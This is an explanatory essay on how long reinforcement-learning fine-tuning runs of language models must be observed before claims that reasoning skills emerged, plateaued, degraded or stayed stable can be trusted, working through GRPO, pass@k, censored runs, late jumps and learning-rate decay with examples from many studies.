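# How long a fine-tuning run must be observed before claims about emerging, stable or declining reasoning can be trusted

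## What does a training run show, and what does it leave unobserved?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Developers use it to give a general model a particular skill, such as working through a mathematics problem in writing before answering. Training proceeds in steps, each of which updates the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and researchers test the model at intervals. From the scores, they conclude that a skill has appeared, that it has not, or that progress has stopped. These conclusions are based on an observation window, the stretch of training between the first and last measured points, and researchers could have continued almost every run for longer.

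In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (March 2025), Dang and Ngo trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using four graphics processors for at most 24 hours. One pass over their 18,615 problems would have taken about 1,500 steps, but the time limit allowed only 500. Within the first 50 to 100 steps, the model's accuracy rose from 63% to 70% on AMC23, a set of American competition problems, and from 83% to 84% on a larger set called MATH-500. After about step 200, both scores fell below their starting points, AMC23 to under 60% and MATH-500 to 80%. The answers grew longer, some became unreadable, and some drifted out of English. Two more runs on an easier mix of problems also produced mixed languages by about step 200, although one of them used a prompt with an instruction to write only in English.

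Dang and Ngo concluded that small models improve quickly and then degrade "with prolonged training under strict length constraints". The training they call prolonged covered a third of one pass over the data. They list this short window as a limitation and say it kept them from exploring what happens beyond step 200.

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) had a larger budget in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, published the same month, but their 7-billion-parameter model stopped improving after several hundred steps. It could not get past 30% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, though the same model reached 33% when trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions. They suggest that the model may be too weak to improve further alone, or that several hundred steps "may be insufficient to surpass the performance bottleneck". Their data don't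 show which explanation is correct. A 32-billion-parameter model in the same report rose from 2% to 37% on AIME and was still improving when the record ends.

Chen and colleagues also trained the same model that Dang and Ngo had started from. Its accuracy on the training problems rose throughout, and its AIME score went from 29% to 39%. So the decline after step 200 does not happen in every training run of a small model. The two recipes differ in data, rewards, learning rate and the number of attempts per step, and we cannot tell from the comparison which of these mattered. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) repeats a criticism from earlier work that researchers often end training after a few hundred steps, before a model has had time to learn new ways of reasoning. This criticism applies to much of the literature discussed here.

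### How the training works, and how researchers score it

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions to problems. Each training step makes it slightly more likely to produce those solutions. Because the data is fixed in advance, the length of a run can be measured in epochs, or full passes over the data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, gives two to three epochs for this stage.

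Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) supplies no solutions. The model samples a group of attempts at one problem, called rollouts, and an automatic checker gives each a reward, typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The update then makes the better rollouts more probable and the worse ones less so. In GRPO, the algorithm that Dang and Ngo used, the weight on rollout *i* is

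A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two of six rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so each correct rollout gets a normalized reward of +1.41 and each wrong one gets −0.71. If all six are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. A skill the model almost never performs correctly therefore provides almost no signal, and its score can stay flat for a long time before it suddenly rises.

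Researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals and test those. Dang and Ngo saved one every 50 steps, so they could date a change only to within that span. They also used a single seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. The seed can matter a lot. In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) ran one setting twice with different seeds, and one run finished at 22.9% accuracy while the other collapsed late and finished at 4.8%. The size of the test matters too. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so the rise from 63% to 70% amounts to about three of them. The fall on MATH-500 is better evidence because it amounts to about twenty problems.

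A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Pass@k is the share of problems it solves at least once in *k* sampled attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, if a model's chances of solving three problems in one attempt are 0.5, 0.1 and 0, its pass@1 is their average, 0.20. With eight attempts, the same model's chances become 0.996, 0.57 and 0, and its pass@8 is 0.52.

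Whether an ability looks new after training can depend on how many tries the model was given beforehand. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 school arithmetic problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning, when it gave its single most probable answer, and right afterwards. On those problems, the model's pass@1 before reinforcement learning was 0.235, but its pass@64 was 1.00, meaning it could already solve all of them within 64 tries.

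### Four claims that rest on a window

Researchers ask an observation window to support four rather different statements, and different evidence would overturn each.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The capability does not emerge | The same recipe, run longer or with another seed, takes the score over a threshold fixed in advance |
| The score has reached its ceiling | The same recipe, run longer, lifts the score clearly and lastingly above the flat stretch |
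| Nothing degraded | Some ability, at some checkpoint inside the window, fell by more than a margin fixed in advance |
| The capability will last | At a later checkpoint the score is back under the threshold |

A training run can show only that a capability did not emerge within the steps observed. Writers who say "it did not emerge" usually mean that this kind of training does not produce the capability, which is a claim about steps nobody ran. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the model has to switch to another. When the earlier training data had shown the switch in only 1 of 232 relevant decisions, none of 30 runs learned it on the normal budget. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs did.

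A ceiling is the score that a given model and recipe would approach with unlimited further training, so the obvious way to test whether a model has reached it is to keep training. After releasing its open model family Olmo 3 in November 2025, the nonprofit laboratory Ai2 resumed reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter model for another 21 days on 224 processors, according to the *Olmo 3* announcement. The model gained more than 5 points on AIME and more than 20 on IFBench, a test of following instructions, so its November scores were well below its ceiling.

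A model that has stopped improving under one training recipe may still improve under another. In *BroRL* (2025), a model that had plateaued after 3,000 steps gained almost nothing from 535 more steps of the same training, but improved once each problem got more rollouts. The plateau was therefore roughly the limit of what the old recipe could achieve, even though the model could still improve.

The claim that nothing degraded covers every ability, but researchers measure only a few, so one more test on a saved checkpoint can refute it without further training. The claim also needs a stated margin. The model card for AIML-TUDA's *Olmo 3.1 7B Think*, which describes about 1,850 extra steps of RLVR on a smaller Olmo model, summarises the result in one line as "reasoning held steady" and in another as stronger reasoning. Both may be fair descriptions of a small positive change, but without a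 margin a reader cannot tell how large a loss would also have counted as steady.

When observation ends also matters. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model by rewarding answers according to a written list of criteria. The validation score peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45. A run that stopped at step 25 would not have shown this decline.

As for lasting, a long stable stretch is encouraging and no more than that. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) checked a plateau that began after 200 to 300 steps by training two variants on to 750 and 900 steps. Neither rose above it, so the belief that the score had levelled off survived the test. But near step 750 one variant dropped from about 0.39 to 0.28 on pass@128, and it recovered only in part. The extra steps supported the claim of a ceiling and refuted the claim of stability. (Some abilities fade while the headline score still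 looks healthy, which is harder to catch.)

### Runs that end before the event

In statistics, a run is censored if it ends before the event of interest occurs, so its length gives only a lower bound on the event's time. The same thing happens when a medical trial closes with some patients still alive. Researchers record that those patients survived at least until the trial closed, rather than treating the closing date as their date of death.

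*Two Clocks* applies the idea to RLVR. Li and colleagues fixed a criterion of failure in advance, chiefly that accuracy falls below half of its best value so far, and gave every run the same budget of 98,304 rollouts. In their main analysis of collapse, 18 of 21 runs failed. For the other three, the budget is only a lower bound on the failure point. The team then estimated the exponent relating rollouts before failure to batch size, with the learning rate adjusted to match. It was −0.08 from the failed runs alone and 0.11 with the three censored runs included. Both estimates are compatible with zero, so leaving out the censored runs changed the estimate but not the conclusion.

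A run can record when one event happened and still be censored for another, meaning that it ended before the other event was seen. Dang and Ngo saw the score fall below its starting value around step 200. They saw no recovery within 500 steps, but the run doesn't show whether one would have come later. The same is true of any skill that had not yet appeared.

### How long is a step?

If the lower bound is "500 steps", it helps to know how much training that is. Step counts alone do not tell.

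In Dang and Ngo's first run, each step covered about 12 problems with six rollouts each, or roughly 75 rollouts. A step in *DeepSeek-R1*'s 32-billion-parameter experiment covered 32 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 512. For their largest model, Chen and colleagues used 128 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 2,048 per step. Short observation windows are still common. In *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), some runs end at step 150, with 128 rollouts per step. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports only 60 iterations, but each covers 1,024 problems with one rollout each, and the 60 iterations make 15 passes over the data.

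| Run | Reported steps | Rollouts per step | Rollouts in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and Ngo, first run | 500 | about 75 | about 37,000 |
| *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, shorter runs | 150 | 128 | 19,200 |
| *Where and What to Reward?* | 60 | 1,024 | 61,440 |
| Li and colleagues, *Two Clocks*, small batch | 1,536 | 64 | 98,304 |
| Li and colleagues, *Two Clocks*, large batch | 192 | 512 | 98,304 |

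The number of weight updates in a reported "step" can vary. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), one step of some methods contains eight updates because the training splits each batch of rollouts into eight pieces. Each of the 60 iterations in the table contains four updates.

Counting samples (rollouts consumed) is better than counting updates. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, call comparison at equal numbers of updates inappropriate, because a run with twice the batch size has seen twice the data after the same number of updates. When they raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, runs with 64 to 1,024 problems per update followed nearly the same curve when plotted against samples, but runs with 2,048 or more departed from it. When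 they doubled the batch size but kept the learning rate fixed, the model needed 67% more samples to reach the same score.

Their runs made one update per batch of rollouts. *Two Clocks* made eight, and found that runs with different batch sizes collapsed after similar numbers of samples but needed different numbers to make the same progress. Without the usual clip, which limits how much one batch can change the model, runs with the large batch collapsed after 56 to 80 updates and a run with the small batch after 648. The small batch lasted about ten times as many updates, but both collapsed after 30,000 to 50,000 samples. With the clip, the large batch needed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many samples as the small one to reach 15% accuracy. So no single conversion rate exists, even between two runs in the same paper.

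The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model, and a poor choice can make training collapse before there is any trend to observe. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) tried a constant learning rate, which earlier work had found stable with large batches, at a batch size of 64, and every method collapsed immediately. Lowering the rate over the run fixed this. But when the decline is fitted to the planned length of the run, a short run differs from the start of a longer one. Dang and Ngo's rate was set to fall to a tenth of its peak by step 500. If they had planned for the full pass of 1,500 steps, which they lacked the resources to run, the rate at step 500 would have been much higher, so their run is not equivalent to the first third of that pass.

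GPU-hours, the number of processors times the hours they ran, measure the computing time a run uses. Dang and Ngo used 96. *Low-probability Tokens* used 81,204 on one run of 3,000 steps, and the Olmo continuation comes to about 113,000. The computing time required largely explains why so many observation windows are short. GPU-hours are a poor measure of learning, because chips differ in speed and longer answers take more hours without adding updates.

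The number of epochs measures how often the model has seen the same problem, which step and sample counts alone do not. After 15 epochs, the model may have begun to memorise answers. In Dang and Ngo's first run, about two thirds of the problems never came up, and by step 200 the model had seen about 2,400 of them, once each. Too much repetition therefore did not cause what went wrong in that run.

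## Why can a reasoning skill stay near zero for hundreds of steps and then appear?

Dang and Ngo stopped their run at step 500, and some skills take about that long to appear. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on puzzles it had never solved. It kept failing almost every time for about 450 steps, then quickly learned to solve nearly all of them.

The puzzles belong to DELTA, a benchmark that Sun and colleagues released in September 2025. They are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The team turned the game into a small programming language with two kinds of machine. One removes a colour from the front of the tape and routes the robot by that colour, and the other adds a colour at the end. In the HAS family of puzzles, the program must accept every robot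 whose tape contains a given pattern (such as green, green, red, blue, blue) and reject the rest. Both the language and the puzzles were new, so the model could not have learned the solutions from its earlier training text.

The team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 742 problems and tested it on 100. Before training, the model produced no full solution in 128 attempts. Each training step used 48 problems with 16 rollouts each.

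Training made no progress when the reward was 1 for a program that passed every test case and 0 for anything else. When the reward was instead the share of test cases passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then stopped, with fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its programs passing every test. Training succeeded when it used this partial reward as a warm-up and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. After the switch, the share of fully correct programs stayed under 1% for about 450 steps. It then rose sharply, and the finished model solved close to 100% of the problems.

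If the team had stopped 400 steps after the switch, they would have seen a flat success rate under 1% after some 307,000 rollouts and about 26 passes over the training problems. The natural conclusion would have been that reinforcement learning cannot teach this model this kind of puzzle. That conclusion would have been wrong even though every measurement was correct. Many readers would still have accepted it, since several researchers were arguing in 2025 that reinforcement learning only sharpens what a model can already do.

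Such a report would also have taken less compute to produce. On 16 GPUs, 1,000 steps took about three days, or roughly 1,150 GPU-hours. At that rate, Dang and Ngo's 96 GPU-hours would have covered about 80 steps.

The same long plateau followed by a jump appeared when Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on REGEX, a related puzzle family, and when a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model was trained on HAS. BouncingSim, a different task, has the model write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating containers. The model could already solve some of the easiest problems, so the team used the all-or-nothing reward from the start. Success on the training problems stayed near zero for a long stretch and then jumped to about 70% around step 200.

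Late jumps therefore occur in more than one model and on more than one puzzle. The figure of 450 steps is less reliable, because the published settings fix a single seed, and a run with another seed might have jumped earlier or later. The timing also depends on the training recipe. The jump came sooner when the team saved up to three recent correct answers to a problem and reused them the next time it came up. Showing the model which test cases it had failed also brought the jump forward, but made training less stable.

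On PREPEND, a harder puzzle family, the partial reward rose modestly and levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. For a long time, the average scores on HAS and PREPEND would have looked much alike. But on HAS the model occasionally wrote a fully correct program, and a training log would record this difference.

Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term from 2022, when Power and colleagues described small networks that memorised their training examples and only much later, and abruptly, got new examples right. The resemblance is partly superficial, because those networks had already mastered their training examples during the flat stretch, while the model in DELTA was still failing on its training problems. It had no correct answers to memorise, so its delay needs a different explanation.

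### How often does a rare success turn up?

Under GRPO, a group of rollouts that all fail provides no learning signal, so a model with a near-zero success rate must first succeed by chance before it can improve. How long this takes depends on the chance of success per attempt and the number of attempts per step, which was 48 × 16 = 768 in DELTA.

| Chance of success per attempt | Average wait for one success | Chance that 128 attempts all fail | Chance that 450 steps pass with no success |
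|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | less than one step | 28% | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 steps | 98.7% | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1,300 steps | 99.99% | 71% |

The third column shows why zero successes in 128 attempts do not mean a zero chance. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance on a problem will almost always fail all 128 times. Even across 100 such problems, or 12,800 attempts, it has a 28% chance of never succeeding. Yet in training the same model would find a correct answer every 13 steps or so, and about 35 of them in 450 steps. (Zero successes do put an upper limit on the chance, and more attempts bring that limit down.)

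The chance of success on any attempt can be so small that no training budget would produce one, though it is never exactly zero, because a language model with unrestricted sampling gives every possible text some probability. The outlook for a 500-step run is fairly good if the chance is 1 in 10,000 and poor if it is 1 in a million, but a test with 128 attempts per problem can hardly distinguish the two.

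A model trained on a large collection of problems gets far fewer attempts at each one. In *LegoEnv* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model trained for 252 steps on a mixture that included 220 especially hard tasks. It solved 48 of them at least once, with a median first success at step 91, and never solved the other 172. But each task came up only twice, with eight attempts each time. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt would still fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time. For this reason, Sun and colleagues recommend tracking the hardest problems separately. They estimate that a jump can take hundreds or even thousands of steps per problem, and few problems in a large mixture get that much practice.

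A first success may also do little to improve the skill. If one rollout in a group of 16 is correct, GRPO gives it a weight of +3.87 and each of the 15 failures −0.26. The update then reinforces only that one answer, which may have been right for reasons that won't help next time. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows formally that the update gets noisier as the number of successes in a group falls, and that a single success leaves nothing to average over.

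Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, followed individual mathematics problems from unsolved to solved. They recorded the time to the first correct rollout and set it to infinity if none appeared before training ended, although such a problem is censored, since longer training might have solved it. From one checkpoint, they continued training in two ways that differed only in the random sampling of rollouts, and averaged each over three runs. In one continuation, 120 problems went from no correct answer in 64 attempts to at least one, but 116 went the other way. In the other, the figures were about 118 and 103. Most of these changes cancel out, so many of them probably reflect luck in sampling from a low success rate rather than lasting learning.

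### A one-parameter model of the wait

Rare successes explain why the curve is flat. A very simple model can show why it then rises so fast. The model is only an illustration, with one skill, one adjustable number and no noise, so every update equals its average value.

Let p be the chance of success, and write it as p = sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the number that training adjusts. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Gradient ascent on p, at rate r, therefore moves z at the speed r p(1 − p), and p itself moves at

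dp/dt = p(1 − p) × r p(1 − p) = r p²(1 − p)².

When p is small, this is close to r p². The square is what makes the start so slow: a model with a tenth of the success rate improves at a hundredth of the speed. Another way to put it is that 1/p falls at the constant rate r. It starts at 1/p₀, where p₀ is the initial chance, and has to come down to a small number, so the escape takes a time of about

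1/(r p₀).

GRPO also divides the update by the standard deviation of the rewards, which for a large group is √(p(1 − p)). That makes small chances grow faster. The equation becomes dp/dt = r [p(1 − p)]^(3/2), and the escape time falls to about

2/(r √p₀).

| Initial chance p₀ | Escape time, plain gradient ascent | Escape time, divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 100/r | about 20/r |
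| 0.0001 | about 10,000/r | about 200/r |

Starting with a chance 100 times smaller makes the wait 100 times longer in the plain version and 10 times longer in the other.

The plain version also produces a curve much like DELTA's. If p starts at p₀ = 0.0001, it has only doubled, to 0.0002, halfway through the wait. After 90% of the wait it is about 0.001, which still looks like zero on an ordinary plot. The climb from 10% to 90% then takes about 27/r, or less than 0.3% of the time spent waiting. The model improves by the same rule before and during the jump, but the early gains are too small to see on the plot.

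The square-root formula holds only when groups are large enough for the measured standard deviation to be close to the true one. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that, in this case, dividing by the standard deviation amounts to gradient ascent on the arcsine of √p instead of on p. With 16 rollouts and a tiny p, most groups contain no success, and dividing by the standard deviation does nothing for them. The paper's formula for finite groups then gives a constant speed-up of √15, or about 3.9. From p₀ = 0.0001, the escape would take roughly 2,600/r, about a quarter of the plain version's 10,000/r but 13 times the ideal 200/r. For a skill near zero, the wait therefore still grows in proportion to 1/p₀.

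This suggests a plausible explanation for the effect of the warm-up in DELTA. The partial reward could not teach the model to write fully correct programs, but it may have raised the chance of one from, say, 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, which would shorten the wait a hundredfold. These numbers are guesses, since the actual chances are unknown. Sun and colleagues also found that a 100-step warm-up helped on problems the model could already solve occasionally, as the formula predicts.

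### Easier problems shorten the wait

A real model trains on many problems at once, and what it learns from one can change its chances of solving another. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory around this, using a one-layer transformer that can already do any single step of a calculation and has to learn to chain L steps together. The transformer gets a reward only if the final result is right.

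Let Δ be the probability that the model takes the right next step minus the probability it gives to an unrelated wrong one. Huang and colleagues prove that, apart from lucky guesses, the success rate on a problem of L steps is close to Δ^L, and the training signal from such problems is proportional to Δ^L (1 − Δ). For simplicity, the table below uses the same Δ for short and long problems, although in the theory Δ is smaller for long ones.

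| Δ | Success on 5-step problems | Success on 45-step problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | about 3 in 100 trillion |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 64% |

Training on the short problems raises Δ. As Δ goes from 0.5 to 0.9, success on the long problems stays under 1%, so anyone who tests only those would see a flat line. When Δ then rises to 0.99, success on the long problems goes from 0.9% to 64%. The easy problems act as a curriculum, even though nobody has put the problems in order.

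However, the curriculum can stall. The factor 1 − Δ shrinks the signal from short problems as the model masters them. If the next problems are only two or three times longer, they begin to provide a signal before that happens, and the model progresses smoothly from one length to the next. If they are much longer, the signal from the short problems nearly disappears before the long ones begin to provide one, and the model improves very slowly in between.

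Huang and colleagues prove that when the gap between one length and the next is large, a model that has reached 99% success on the first takes time of order (L_max/η) × d^(C−1) to reach 1% on the next. Here L_max is the longest length, η is the learning rate, d is the number of possible states, and C is a constant that depends on how sharply the model performs single steps. The rise from 1% to 99% takes at most about (L_max/η) × L, which is far shorter than the plateau before it when d is large. Small gaps shorten the plateau by a factor that grows as a power of d.

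They also tested the idea by training real language models to multiply two numbers of equal length. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored above 90% within 100 steps when trained only on 3-digit or only on 4-digit numbers. When trained only on 5-digit numbers, it scored zero for all 1,000 steps. A larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, learned 4, 5 and 6 digits without trouble, so how long a skill stays near zero depends on the model as well as the task.

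Mixtures of digit lengths behaved as the theory predicts. When the lengths were close together, the score on each rose sharply soon after the score on the next easier one, and even the hardest reached a non-trivial score. When the gaps were wide, such as 3, 6 and 9 digits for the smaller model, the score on the middle length took a long time to rise and the score on the hardest stayed at zero until the run ended. That result is consistent with either a very long delay or no learning at all. A long delay is more likely under the theory, but the theory covers a much simpler network.

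In this theory, problems differ only in length. That is too simple, because an easier problem also has to exercise the skill that the harder one needs. Sun and colleagues tried replacing the warm-up with easier puzzles. They first trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. After REGEX, which is also about finding patterns in the tape, the model mastered HAS almost completely. After COMPR, which treats the tape as a number and compares it with a threshold, its score on HAS stayed low.

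Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found the same with a path-finding task. The model sees a list of links that form a star, with ten branches of ten points each, and must write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. When trained only on this task, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved it in runs limited to 24 hours or 1,000 iterations. Three methods designed for rare rewards also failed. When half of the training problems had five branches of five points instead, the model learned to solve the ten-branch problems with ordinary reinforcement learning.

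Adding very easy problems did not help the model learn the hard ones. When the easy problems had only two branches, the model learned to try two and then commit to an answer. When their branches had only two points, it learned to look the answer up in the list. In both cases the average training reward settled near 0.5, because the model had learned the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half. But when Prakash and Buvanesh put all four kinds of problem into one mixture, the model learned them all, so a developer who doesn't know which problems will help can include a wide range.

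Hints can serve the same purpose. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the model some guided attempts at a problem when its unguided ones fail. It shows that, for the same total number of attempts, this raises the chance of finding a success if and only if a guided attempt is more likely to succeed than an unguided one. For example, if each unguided attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 16 attempts have a 0.16% chance of at least one success. If eight of the 16 come with a hint that raises the chance per attempt to 5%, the chance of at least one success rises to 34%.

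### Flat curves that more steps will not cure

DELTA does not show that a skill will always appear if training continues long enough. Prakash and Buvanesh trained two of their failing methods about five times longer than the others to see whether learning would start late, and it did not. This check may be weaker than it sounds, because each iteration of those two methods took about five times as long. If "longer" refers to hours, the model may have received about the same number of updates as it did with the other methods.

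Stronger evidence comes from theory. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task with two separate chains of n points each. The model gets all the links in arbitrary order, plus a starting point, and must name the end of the chain containing that point. Problems that start close to the end take few steps and count as simple.

They prove two results for a one-layer transformer that starts with a slight tendency to move in the right direction. If a fixed share c of the training problems is simple, and the rest meet a further condition that is probably unnecessary, the model learns to take the right step with probability at least 1 − ε in a time of order n²/(c ε²). If every training problem instead starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour stays within ε of where it began until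 a time of about ε² e^(κn), where κ is a positive constant independent of n.

The value of κ depends on the details, but if it is 0.5, going from chains of 20 to chains of 40 makes the first time four times longer and the second about 22,000 times longer. In the second case, the curve will eventually rise, but only after more training than any laboratory could run.

The flat stretch here has a different cause from the one in DELTA, because success has almost nothing to do with whether the individual steps were right. A model that hops between the two chains still reaches the correct end about half the time, so on long chains its score sits near 50% and rewards are common. A larger batch would not help, since the proof already uses the exact average update. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) raises the question of whether some positive reward is enough for a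 model to learn a hard problem, and for this task it is not.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations that vary in how much reasoning they need. Training only on problems of complexity 15 gave 52.9% accuracy on problems of that complexity. A mixture of complexities from 1 to 15 gave 96.2%, and a mixture from 1 to 10, which included no problems of the tested complexity, still gave 91.6%. Simple problems helped a great deal even when the researchers held the training budget and the share of the hardest problems fixed.

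This is good evidence that the right data helped more than extra practice on the target problems, but weaker evidence that the run on hard problems alone would never have caught up. The team ruled out insufficient training because the training loss had levelled off, but the curve in DELTA had been level for 450 steps before it jumped. A model that gets 52.9% right is also clearly not stuck where it started, as the theorem predicts it would be.

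Two flat curves can therefore look the same but call for different responses. A larger budget was enough for most of the tool-switching runs by Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, while the model in the chain task would need different data. The length of the flat stretch does not distinguish these cases, but checking whether the training set contains related problems that the model sometimes solves by correct reasoning might.

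### Deeper reasoning takes more steps

If harder skills take longer to appear, a fixed observation window will favour easy ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the wait depends on difficulty in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*. They generated logic problems in which the model has to pick which of four statements follows from a list of facts and rules. They could set the kind of logic and the depth of the proof, meaning the number of successive inferences it requires. For each setting, they trained Qwen3-4B on problems of every depth up to a maximum D and counted the steps until it got 90% of new problems right.

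The number of steps grew as a power of the depth, D^γ, and the exponent γ was larger for richer logics.

| Logic in the problems | Exponent γ | Increase in steps when depth doubles |
|---|---|---|
| "If–then" rules only | 1.05 | 2.1 times |
| with "and" added | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
| with "not" added | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| with "or" added | 2.11 | 4.3 times |
| with "for all" added | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

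If a skill in the last row needs 100 steps at some depth, it needs about 600 at twice that depth. A study that stops at 500 steps would therefore report that the model masters the shallower task and falls short on the deeper one. A reader could easily mistake this for a limit on how deeply the model can reason, when it shows only that 500 steps were too few.

Training data changed the exponent here too. For problems with "if–then" and "and", the exponent was 1.33 with a curriculum that raised the depth whenever the model reached 70% accuracy, 1.70 with an even mixture of depths, and 2.36 with only the deepest problems, which also had the most variation between seeds. The point at which the model began to write long chains of reasoning may explain the difference. In the training records, this happened at about the same stage with the curriculum, whatever the final depth. With the other two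 methods, it happened later and more erratically as the problems got deeper.

A power law with an exponent of 2.36 still grows far more slowly than the exponential delay that Ran-Milo and colleagues prove for training without simple examples. The most likely reason is that Qwen3-4B had extensive training before the logic training began, and probably solves some of the deep problems by sound reasoning from the beginning, whereas the one-layer transformer starts with little more than a slight bias toward the right direction. The range of depths also matters. Wang and colleagues found that a power law fitted their even mixtures better than an exponential did in all five logics, but only over the depths they tested. A model that starts closer to zero on much deeper problems could take far longer to start improving.

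## What makes a training curve go flat before its ceiling?

The flat curves in the last section sat near zero because learning had barely begun. A curve can also rise, level off at 25% or 40%, and stay there. Sometimes that score is the best the model can do, as researchers tend to report, but several other things can also flatten a curve. Most of them leave evidence in the training logs.

Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, supply the vocabulary. Their survey leaves out reinforcement learning, but the definitions carry over. Their term for the ceiling is the limit performance, C∞. The saturation point is the earliest step s from which the score C stays within a small distance ε of that limit:

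|C(t) − C∞| < ε for every t ≥ s.

Everything after the saturation point is the final plateau. An intermediate plateau is a stretch of almost constant performance somewhere before it.

Whether a plateau is final depends on every later step, including steps that were never run. Two runs can have identical scores up to step 500 even though one has reached its final plateau and the other is on an intermediate one.

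Some curves look flat while the score is still rising. Mohr and van Rijn define a "pre-exponential point", after which multiplying the amount of training by some factor, such as 2 or 10, improves the score by less than a small fixed amount. If a model gains two points every time the number of steps doubles, it gains two points between steps 500 and 1,000 but only 0.3 between steps 900 and 1,000. On an ordinary plot, those last 100 steps look like a plateau.

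### A learning rate that has run down

Many recipes lower the learning rate along a cosine curve. If the peak rate is η_max and the planned length is T steps, the rate at step t is

η(t) = η_max × (1 + cos(πt/T)) / 2.

In a 600-step run where the learning rate falls to half its peak by step 300 and to 7% of it by step 500, the last 100 steps account for less than 1% of the learning rate summed over the run. The score can hardly move in those steps, however much the model still has to learn. Plotting the learning rate under the score is enough to raise the suspicion that this decay flattened the curve. To test it, researchers can restart from the last checkpoint at a higher, constant rate.

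Too high a learning rate can also flatten a curve. Terry, Jayakumar and De Alwis (2021) note in *Statistically Significant Stopping of Neural Network Training* that a network that has stopped improving will generally start learning again when the rate is lowered. A flat curve at a constant rate therefore calls for a test at a lower rate.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) describes a restart of the first kind. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO for 600 steps, until the score levelled off. They attribute the plateau to cosine decay of the learning rate. They report that accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408 during 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate.

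What this means depends on which accuracy they measured. In their training, an answer earned a reward only if the number was right and stood inside an answer tag or a box. They therefore scored every answer in three ways:

- Strict accuracy requires the right number and the wrapper, just as the reward does.
- Lenient accuracy ignores the wrapper and takes the final number in the text if there is no box or tag.
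- Tag-rate is the share of answers with a valid wrapper, right or wrong.

Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy times tag-rate. At the end of the first run, for example, the product was 0.308 × 0.533 = 0.164, and the measured strict accuracy was 0.175.

| Model | Strict | Lenient | Tag-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| End of the first run | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |
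| Starting row for the restart | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.108 |
| After 2,000 steps at a constant rate | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.983 |

If the restart began at the plateau, the third row's tag-rate should be near 0.533. Instead, the row is labelled "base" and its figures resemble those of the model before any reinforcement learning. The original model may be there only as a reference point. Or the 2,000 steps may have begun from that model, in which case there was no restart, and the comparison is between a short run with a falling rate and a long run with a constant one.

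Either way, the end of the first run is the right baseline for a claim about escaping its plateau, so the lenient scores to compare are 0.308 and 0.408. The published 95% interval around 0.308 runs from 0.233 to 0.396, which is what 37 correct answers out of 120 would give. If the later test was the same size, 0.408 means 49 out of 120. Pooling the two samples gives an overall accuracy of 0.358, and the standard test for a difference is

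z = (0.408 − 0.308) / √(0.358 × 0.642 × 2/120) ≈ 1.6.

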